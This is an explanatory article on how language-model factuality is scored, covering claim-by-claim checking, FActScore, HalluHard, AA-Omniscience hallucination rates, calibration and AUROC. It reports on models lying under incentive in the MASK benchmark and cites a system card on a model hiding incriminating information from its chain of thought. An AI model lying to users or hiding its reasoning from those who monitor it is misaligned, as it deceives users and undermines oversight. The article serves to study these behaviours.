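# Reality-alignment scores for language models: checking outputs and reasoning against the facts

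## What a reality-alignment score would measure

A reality-alignment score measures how closely a language model's output agrees with the facts. No standard metric has this name, but researchers estimate this agreement in many ways, under headings such as factuality, faithfulness, truthfulness and hallucination rate. They are interested in it because language models write text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. Researchers usually call a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*.

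The existing measures do not share a scale, partly because they compare different things. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) analysed 105 evaluation methods and called the field fragmented. Some of the metrics compared in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, while others measure how similar the two are in meaning. A sentence with one wrong year shares nearly all its words with the correct sentence, so counting shared words gives it a high score. The proposal with the closest name, *Reality-Aligned Intelligence Explained* on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion site, addresses a different problem, the gap between what a companion chatbot is and how it presents itself to users.

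Some methods check claims against outside sources. Others use only the model's stated confidence, its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, or the numbers it computes internally. Whether the second kind can show that a model has departed from the facts depends on what the score measures.

### Four things the number could track

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that three things must be specified before anyone can call an output a hallucination: a reference world (the record of what counts as true), a view (the part of that record available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). In their opening example, a prompt includes the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real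 address. A researcher who works on summaries might well mark the reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who works on general question answering would mark it as true.

The scheme settles what to compare an output with. It leaves aside what the model itself represents as true and how sure the model is, and those are the only things a check from inside can reach. So a score could track any of four targets:

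- the truth of a claim in the world;
- its support in a given source;
- its agreement with what the model itself represents as true;
- the model's confidence in it.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a conflict with the world a factuality hallucination and a departure from the prompt or context a faithfulness hallucination. All four targets usually agree, so evaluators may be tempted to measure an easier one and report it as another. The targets disagree in cases like these.

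Suppose a press release gives 2019 as the year a bridge opened, but the bridge opened in 2021. A model that summarises the release and repeats 2019 has done what the user asked. Its claim is false even though it is grounded, meaning that a named source supports it.

A user asks for the birthday of an obscure engineer. The model has no information about him, guesses "12 May", and happens to be right. The claim is true, but the model's confidence in it should be about one in 365.

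Suppose a model makes a confident error by answering that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, an example that Liu and colleagues also use. It puts a probability of 97% on Murakami and names him every time. The claim agrees with everything the model represents, but it is false because Jon Fosse won the prize.

A model lies if it names Fosse whenever someone asks neutrally, but writes that Murakami won when asked for publicity copy that would benefit from that claim.

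| Case | True? | Supported by the given source? | Agrees with what the model represents as true? | Model's confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary of a false document | No | Yes | Either way | Any |
| Lucky guess | Yes | No source given | No settled view | Low |
| Confident error | No | No source given | Yes | High |
| Lie | No | No source given | No | Low |

A false sentence from a model can be an unlucky guess, a confident error or a lie. In a confident error, the model represents the claim as true. In a guess, it doesn't clearly represent the claim as true or false but answers anyway. In a lie, it represents the claim as false and asserts it so that someone will accept it. An internal check could in principle detect the uncertainty in a guess, or the mismatch in a lie between what the model represents and what it asserts, but a confident error may involve neither.

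Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test to separate lies from errors. For each of 1,500 examples, they gave the model a prompt that created an incentive to misstate a fact. They also asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and took a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief. They measured honesty by comparing the statement under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Among ten well-known models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are no guide to current ones, but the opposite trends are still good evidence that honesty and accuracy are distinct. However,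 the test does not check intent separately, and relies instead on examples written so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

"Belief" in that test is itself an output, the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it. Belief can also be defined from the model's internals. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether a sentence is true. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) define a model's truth belief in a claim as the probability that an ideal, perfectly calibrated probe would assign to the claim after reading all the internal information the model produced. They acknowledge that nobody can build this probe, but the definition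 is useful because it separates unsupported claims that leave a trace inside the model from those for which the model may lack the information needed to recognise the problem. No internal detector can identify claims that leave no trace.

### From claims to a score

Truth in the world is the target that the name promises, so the definition starts there. Take an answer and split it into *claims*, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. "Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022" contains two. "Transformers are more elegant than older networks" contains none, since it expresses a preference. For an answer with *n* claims, let *t*ᵢ be 1 if claim *i* is true and 0 if it is false. The ideal score is the share of true claims:

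*R* = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) / *n*

Someone with a fresh answer in hand does not know the *t*'s. What a method can supply is an estimated probability *p*ᵢ that each claim is true, and the estimated score is the average of those:

*E* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie came from Warsaw, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and died in Paris. She actually died in a sanatorium in the French Alps, so three of the four claims are true and the ideal score is 0.75. Three imaginary estimators might rate the answer as follows.

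| Claim | True? | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came from Warsaw | Yes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Shared the 1903 physics prize | Yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Won the 1911 chemistry prize | Yes | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Died in Paris | No | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| **Score** | **0.75** | **0.80** | **0.99** | **0.75** |

Estimator B ranks the claims perfectly, with the false one last, but its score is what a nearly flawless answer would get. Estimator C gets the score exactly right but doesn't show which claim to distrust. Estimator A is the useful one, although its score is off by 0.05.

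The score also depends on choices that the formula does not show, such as how to treat a claim that nobody can check. Liu and colleagues label such claims "unknown" and do not count them as hallucinations, whereas Raimondi and colleagues put unverifiable and contradicted claims under one label in their experiments. An answer with three true claims and one uncheckable claim scores 1.0 if the uncheckable claim is excluded and 0.75 if it counts as false. Another choice is which reference to check claims against. No complete record of the world exists for open questions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the reference will be bounded and dated, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. *R* then measures agreement with that snapshot, so its accuracy depends on the snapshot's accuracy.

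A share of true claims also rewards saying little, and a model that makes no claims gets no score at all. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much abstaining matters on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. There, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers, but on the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer about 99% of the time, compared with about 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Among the questions each model chose to answer, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 46%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall across many subjects, accounts for this by penalising wrong guesses and reporting accuracy and hallucination rate separately. A reality-alignment score likewise needs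 to be reported with at least a count of the claims the model made.

The unit can also be larger than a claim, such as a whole response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, puts incorrect claims at 12.7% for the model o3 and responses with a major incorrect claim at 22.0%. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures are 4.5% and 4.8%. At roughly seven and a half claims per response, errors scattered independently at 4.5% would affect about 29% of responses. The reported figure is probably lower through some mixture of two causes: the response count includes only major errors, and errors cluster in a minority of answers. No formula converts one rate into the other. The labels behind such rates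 are also uncertain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that other models detected the errors and may make errors themselves.

The reasoning step is a unit of scoring between the claim and the whole answer. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer, and a score can follow it step by step while the model is still writing. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes a model that rightly rejects a mortgage application but cites a threshold of 0.7 where the guidelines have 0.6. The final answer gets a perfect score, so only a score for the reasoning would reflect the error. If the next applicant had a ratio of 0.65, the same error would lead to a wrong decision. However, a score for the chain of thought covers only what the model writes, and the model can leave things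 out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### Why the estimate needs calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and frequency, so about 80% of the claims that a calibrated estimator puts at 80% turn out to be true. If the *p*'s are calibrated, the average of the estimated score *E* over many answers equals the average of the ideal score *R*, even when errors come in clusters. Without calibration, the two averages need not match. Estimator B's 0.99 then can't be read as a probability, and a reader who treats it as one is worse off than a reader who has no score.

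Many detectors do not produce probabilities. The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues, for example, is a whole number. It treats the hidden states for a text as a table of numbers and counts the independent directions in which they vary strongly, relative to the strongest one. Raimondi and colleagues hypothesize that the hidden states spread over more directions when a text conflicts with the model's own information. We can only judge whether a D-Score of 14 is alarming or ordinary by comparing it with scores for texts with known labels, so the method uses such texts to set its threshold.

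The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the claims:

ECE = Σ (share of claims in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, claims in the top bin have an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.17. If that bin holds half of all claims, it adds 0.085 to the total.

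Pesaranghader and Li recommend this measure as the remedy for confident errors. They point out that measures of a model's uncertainty fail completely when the model gives the same wrong answer every time with high probability, and they argue that calibration error covers these cases. That seems only half right. Calibration error is computed over a batch of claims that someone has already checked, so it draws on information from outside the model. A large value indicates that the model is overconfident in general, and readers can correct for this by, for example, treating 0.92 as 0.75 from then on. But they still can't tell from the calibration error which of the claims at 0.92 are false.

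A model can also be well calibrated but ignorant. Liu and colleagues imagine a web agent whose internal picture of a page leaves out the page's "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it reports that it is unsure how to proceed. It has asserted nothing false, but it still fails the task.

### Ranking, false alarms and base rates

Most papers on detectors report how well a detector ranks claims and don't report its calibration. The standard measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. Suppose two false claims have suspicion ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false claim has the higher rating in five of the six possible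 pairs of a false claim with a true one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every rating would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Estimator B from the Curie example would score 1.0 on its four claims.

AUROC also doesn't account for how common false claims are, which may be the more serious omission for anyone who has to act on the flags. A detector that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones has an AUROC of 0.85 regardless of how many claims are false. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so 30% of its flags are right. If 400 are false, it flags 320 false claims and 60 true ones, so 84% of its flags are right.

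| False claims per 1,000 | False claims caught | True claims flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% | 10 |
| 400 | 320 | 60 | 380 | 84% | 80 |

The arithmetic is shorter with odds. This detector is eight times as likely to flag a false claim as a true one (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by eight. Starting odds of 50 to 950 become 400 to 950, and starting odds of 400 to 600 become 3,200 to 600.

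Both settings are realistic. OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect on ChatGPT traffic with web search on, which is close to the lower rate. With web search off, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult prompts than the model it replaced. A cut of that size would reduce 50 false claims per 1,000 to 20. The same detector would then catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 98 true claims, so only 14% of its flags would be right. As a model makes fewer errors, its detector has to improve too, or a smaller share of its flags will be right.

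A shift in the base rate also undoes calibration. Suppose someone calibrates the detector where 5% of claims are false. A flagged claim then gets a 30% probability of being false and an unflagged one about 1%, and the estimated score is correct on average. If the detector is then used with the same probabilities where 40% of claims are false, the estimated score is 0.88, although the share of claims that are true is 0.60. The detector still catches the same fraction of false claims, and nothing in its output reveals the mistake for certain. The rise in flags from 135 to 380 per 1,000 claims is a hint, but it could equally mean that the detector has begun to flag more true claims. Finding out which requires checking a sample of the claims against the facts.

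## Checking each claim against outside sources

The most direct way to estimate a reality-alignment score is to split the answer into separate claims and check each one against outside sources. The check doesn't depend on how confident the model is, so it can catch confident errors. Researchers also use the verdicts as the standard for testing methods that look only at the model itself, and some train probes on them, so any mistakes in the verdicts carry over into that work.

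### One biography, claim by claim

Suppose a model writes: "Ada Lovelace, born in London in 1815, was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron. He taught her mathematics. In 1843 she published notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. She also kept a parrot." A checker, which can be a person or another language model, goes through five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. The first sentence contains three: her birthplace, her year of birth and her father.
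2. Make each claim stand alone. Nobody can look up "He taught her mathematics" until it reads "Lord Byron taught Ada Lovelace mathematics".
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim, either from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from a web search.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
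| Lovelace was born in London | Biographies agree | Yes |
| Lovelace was born in 1815 | Biographies agree | Yes |
| Lord Byron was her father | Biographies agree | Yes |
| Lord Byron taught her mathematics | He left England for good when she was a baby | No |
| She published notes on the Analytical Engine in 1843 | The notes survive | Yes |
| She kept a parrot | Suppose the search finds nothing | No |

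The score is 4/6, or 0.67. The evidence contradicts the claim about mathematics lessons, but nothing rules out the claim about the parrot. A checker who excludes the parrot claim as uncheckable gets 4/5, or 0.80. Mistakes in the first two steps also matter. If the splitter replaced "He" with "Charles Babbage", the search would test a claim the model never made.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this procedure into a measure. They call the claims atomic facts. For a response *y* and a knowledge source *C*,

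*f*(*y*) = (number of atomic facts in *y* that *C* supports) / (number of atomic facts in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it responds to. This is the ideal score *R*, except that it measures whether *C* supports each fact instead of whether the fact is true. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether *C* supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the pieces of information in *C* neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and English Wikipedia as the source because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. Even so, the score gives a claim about Lovelace's parrot the same weight as a claim about her father.

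FActScore began with human checkers. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, annotators corrected a machine-made list of the atomic facts in each biography, and other annotators labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Where two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but it is worth remembering that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

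Each biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost about $4 to check by hand, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages about a fact, gives a language model the fact and the passages, and asks "True or False?" For comparison, they also asked the question without passages, so the model could use only what it had learned in training.

That comparison is also evidence on whether a model can check itself. Without passages, ChatGPT scored its own biographies at 90.1%, while human evaluators scored them at 58.3%. With passages, its estimate fell to 65.1%, which cut the overestimate from about 32 percentage points to about 7. This was a 2023 model answering the simplest possible question about its own claims, and there are subtler ways to ask, but it clearly approved many of its own errors when it had no outside evidence to check them against.

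Min and colleagues report that their automatic estimates come within two points of the human scores, but that holds only for the best variant for each system. One variant used a small open model, Inst-LLaMA, and accepted a fact only if it also passed a second test of how well its wording matched Wikipedia's text. This variant was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Another variant, which used ChatGPT with passages to check the facts, was off by only 0.8 for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT. Someone with a new model and no human labels can't tell which variant to trust, and Min and colleagues advise running both.

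A total can also be close to correct when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts, but most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as supported, which pushed the total up. The Inst-LLaMA variant made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out, so it is suitable for comparing whole models. ChatGPT's verdicts are better for identifying which sentences to distrust.

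### Searching the web, and rewarding coverage

Wikipedia has no page for most of what people ask about. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead. As *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a language model first extracts self-contained claims from the answer. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

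Fan and colleagues also compared SAFE with two postgraduate students, who labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The labelling took around ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. SAFE agreed with the students' consensus on 94.0% of claims when judging whether the cited work was real and correctly described, but on only 81.8% when judging whether the work supported the claim. The two students agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims on that second question. SAFE probably agreed less often there because it reads only the short snippets on the results page, not the source itself. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

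Both procedures, as described so far, measure only *precision*, the share of claims that are supported, so they reward saying little, just as *R* does. FActScore also leaves out prompts that the model declines. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies, and InstructGPT declined 0.5%. In the automatic evaluation, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts with the score.

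Wei and colleagues went further and built coverage into the score. Their measure, F1@K, requires someone to choose *K*, the number of supported facts that a reader would want. If an answer contains *S* supported facts, its recall is *S*/*K*, with a maximum of 1, and

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported facts scores zero. For the Lovelace biography with *K* = 10, precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.4, so the score is 0.50. An answer that says only "Ada Lovelace was born in London" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so it scores 0.18. *K* is the weak point because someone who asked only where Lovelace was born needs one fact, while a biographer needs hundreds.

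### A document or a citation

Several current benchmarks avoid an open-ended search by fixing the source in advance. In FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, each question comes with a document, and judge models decide whether the document supports the answer. The score therefore measures only grounding in the document, so a faithful summary of the mistaken press release about the bridge would pass. Fan and colleagues object that such tests also measure how well a model follows instructions, since a model told to use only the document may fail for adding a true fact from memory.

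HalluHard, their own benchmark, leaves the choice of source to the model. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Having citations is no evidence of accuracy by itself: in PerplexityAI's biographies, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones. So the judging model in HalluHard looks for each cited source, opens the full text where it can, including PDFs, and asks two things. Does the source exist as described, and does it support the claim? A claim counts as a hallucination if either answer is no:

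hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and verifiable

The judge samples five claims from each answer, which keeps long and short answers comparable. In one example, a model wrote that the benchmark SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper it cited exists, but it describes a requirement that answers should not change over time. A checker who only confirmed that the paper was real would have passed the claim.

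The models cited sources that did not support their claims more often than they gave faulty references. On research questions without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 38.6% of claims and a source that did not support the content for 83.9%. With web search, those figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode improved from 28.1% to 6.4% on references, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% on content. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they often cited real papers whose details they could not check.

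Across all four subjects, Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it. Developers have since released stronger models. These rates also don't measure how often claims are false, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the same conversation, probably because the model treated its own earlier text as evidence.

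### What a "hallucination rate" counts

*AA-Omniscience* tests models without documents or search. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used an automated agent to write questions from authoritative sources and stored a short reference answer for each, so splitting and retrieval are finished before the model sees the question. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once without tools. In the original design, the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident.

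A grading model then classifies each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect, or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. An admission of not knowing counts as not attempted.

The definition of the hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

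hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so readers may mistake it for a share of all questions. The same is true of the SimpleQA figures of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

| | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10/20 = 50% |
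| Model Y | 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 10/80 = 12.5% |

Both models give ten wrong answers. Model X's hallucination rate is four times as high because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer questions on which it could abstain.

This affects how to read a figure that circulated in November 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". By the definition above, the model answered wrongly on 4.2% of the questions that it failed to get right, which is a smaller share of all questions. The figure matches the rounded 4% that Artificial Analysis showed in early December for Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting also had 4%, and these were the two lowest rates. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Carbon at its high setting at 11%, compared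 with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The benchmark's main result is a net score, which counts a wrong answer as heavily as a right one:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

In December, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrong. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. This hallucination rate is more than five times that of Carbon at the high setting. The table below applies the same arithmetic to four models, per 100 questions. The counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded, and the last column leaves out partially correct answers.

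| Model and setting | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

The last column matters most to someone reading an answer, and there the gap between Fable 5.2 and Carbon narrows to less than a factor of two. Fable 5.2 even does better than Opus 5.5 in that column, despite a higher hallucination rate. Which model is preferable depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, since Argon gives about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.2 but also 31 fewer right ones.

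Accuracy and hallucination rate can also rise together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on the older set of questions. The model attempted 93.4% of them and got 67.2% right, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The two models had the same net score because Claude Fable 5.1 gave about as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones.

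At the other extreme, a model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. But a model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate. The third lowest in December, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone.

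### From a model's rate to a single answer

None of these rates is a score for a particular output. If a reader gave each of Fable 5.2's answers a 13% chance of being wrong, those scores would have the same defect as Estimator C's scores in the Curie example.

The scores might not be right even on average for questions unlike the benchmark's. Artificial Analysis selects questions that are difficult for current models. When it removed the ones that had become too easy, most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed. Users will see a lower error rate than the benchmark's when they ask about well-known history, and may well see a higher one when they ask about obscure people.

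The rate may also describe more than one model. When safety filters flag a question put to Anthropic's Fable 5, the question is sometimes passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of tasks in its main set of tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The results for Fable 5.2 carry a "Default Fallback" label, which suggests a few of its answers also came from a different model.

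Scoring an answer means running the five steps on it, which has become affordable. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 in search fees, plus the charges for the judging model, GPT-5-mini, to check roughly 120 claims in ten responses. Human checkers would have needed hours. The cost still adds up over a whole benchmark, and Fan and colleagues checked only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three subjects where they used citations.

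### Errors in the check itself

The judging model is one source of error. HalluHard's judge, which reads full texts, agreed with the human consensus on 87.9% of the decisions about content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. On a sample of about 120 claims, the difference is about seven claims, so it's only weak evidence that reading full texts helps. The 12% disagreement matters more for the rest of the subject. If the humans were right, a perfect internal detector tested against this judge's labels would appear wrong on about one claim in eight, and a flawed detector that shared the judge's errors could score higher.

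The sources can also be incomplete or inconsistent. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. Another seven were marked unsupported only because the relevant page didn't mention them. Five were opinions, one was irrelevant, and three were annotators' mistakes. In the remaining case, Wikipedia contradicted itself about how many awards a director had won for a film.

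A claim's absence from a page is stronger evidence of an error when the page would normally include that kind of information. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, but the page about her doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. That is decent evidence of an error, since a notable role would probably appear on at least one of them. If the claim were that someone owned a parrot, its absence would show little, because encyclopedias don't usually record such details. Absence is therefore weakest as evidence when claims concern obscure people or minor details, and models also make more errors about obscure people.

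Facts that change are harder to check because sources written at different times may disagree. Benchmark designers mostly avoid this problem by choosing questions with stable answers, as in SimpleQA, or by adding a year or version number to the question. Someone checking everyday answers can't choose or reword the questions. If a model names a city's mayor a week after an election, one search result may support the claim and another may contradict it, so the checker has to work out which page is newer.

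As models improve, errors in the reference answers account for a larger share of the mistakes a test records. With web search, GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, and the SimpleQA paper estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's items contain errors. More than half of the model's apparent mistakes could therefore be errors in the benchmark.

Reasoning is the hardest thing to check this way, because many steps have no source. In the mortgage example, a checker can look up whether the guidelines set the threshold at 0.6 or 0.7, but it needs arithmetic to check the model's total for an applicant's debts and logic to check whether the rejection follows. Fan and colleagues had a version of this problem with computer code. When they searched the web for a function call from an answer, the search could return "not found" just because the model had defined the function itself a few lines earlier.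 They stopped checking code claim by claim and had the judge read each response as a whole.

A chain of thought is full of local definitions and intermediate results. Fan and colleagues leave reasoning errors out of their definition of hallucination, so an argument can reach a false conclusion from claims that all pass the check. For example, a model can incorrectly subtract one well-sourced date from another and build the rest of its argument on the result, and a search for that result may find nothing.

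## Asking the model how likely it is to be right

Checking claims against sources takes time and money, and many reasoning steps have no source to check. Asking the model how likely its answer is to be right is much cheaper, and the reply can be used as the *p* in the estimated score *E*. These replies are useful if they match how often the model is right and are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration measures the first and AUROC measures the second, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

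### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic. It tested four models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as chat assistants.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, but the probability of an answer depends on its wording as well as its truth, so that probability alone doesn't show how likely the answer is to be right. A model that gives nearly all its probability to the correct first US president still has to divide it among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions of the name.

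Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by turning the judgement into a choice between two labels. The prompt gives a question, such as who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and a proposed answer, such as "Haruki Murakami". It then lists "(A) True" and "(B) False" and ends with "The proposed answer is:". *P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" coming next. A *P(True)* of 0.80 means the model rates the answer as 80% likely to be correct.

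When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, half of them correct, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder to judge. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With twenty solved examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, but the examples improved AUROC much less. The examples included correct verdicts, so some of the calibration came from people having already checked answers.

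Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. This is probably because a model's wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible, since it uses the same knowledge to write and judge them. Still, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Showing the model five of its answers to the same question before asking about one of them further improved its judgements of short answers, but helped less with computer code and worked solutions to maths problems.

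Kadavath and colleagues also tried one model that had been trained further on human ratings, as chat assistants are. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated because they were too extreme, but a single correction largely fixed them on three tests. The correction divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.76. The order stays the same, so if the claim at 0.99 is false and the claim at 0.95 is true, the false one still gets the higher probability. Choosing the 2.5 also requires comparing the model's probabilities with the right answers.

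### P(IK): predicting success before answering

*P(IK)*, short for "I know", is the model's probability that it will answer a question correctly. Unlike P(True), it is estimated before the model has proposed an answer. Kadavath and colleagues first considered asking for this probability in words ("With what confidence could you answer this question?"), but early experiments didn't show the gains they had hoped for. They instead added a small extra output to the model, which computes a number between 0 and 1 from the hidden state at the last token of the question.

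To train the extra output, the researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and compared its answers with the reference answer. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which pushes P(IK) towards 0.67. They then trained the whole model, including the extra output, on these labels.

The model estimates the chance that its answer is right, which isn't always a measure of its knowledge. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it has a 74% chance of being right.

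On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. To find out whether this would carry over, Kadavath and colleagues tested the same predictor on tasks it had not trained on, and compared it with one that had trained on four kinds of task. They reported AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0

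Lower is better, and anyone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

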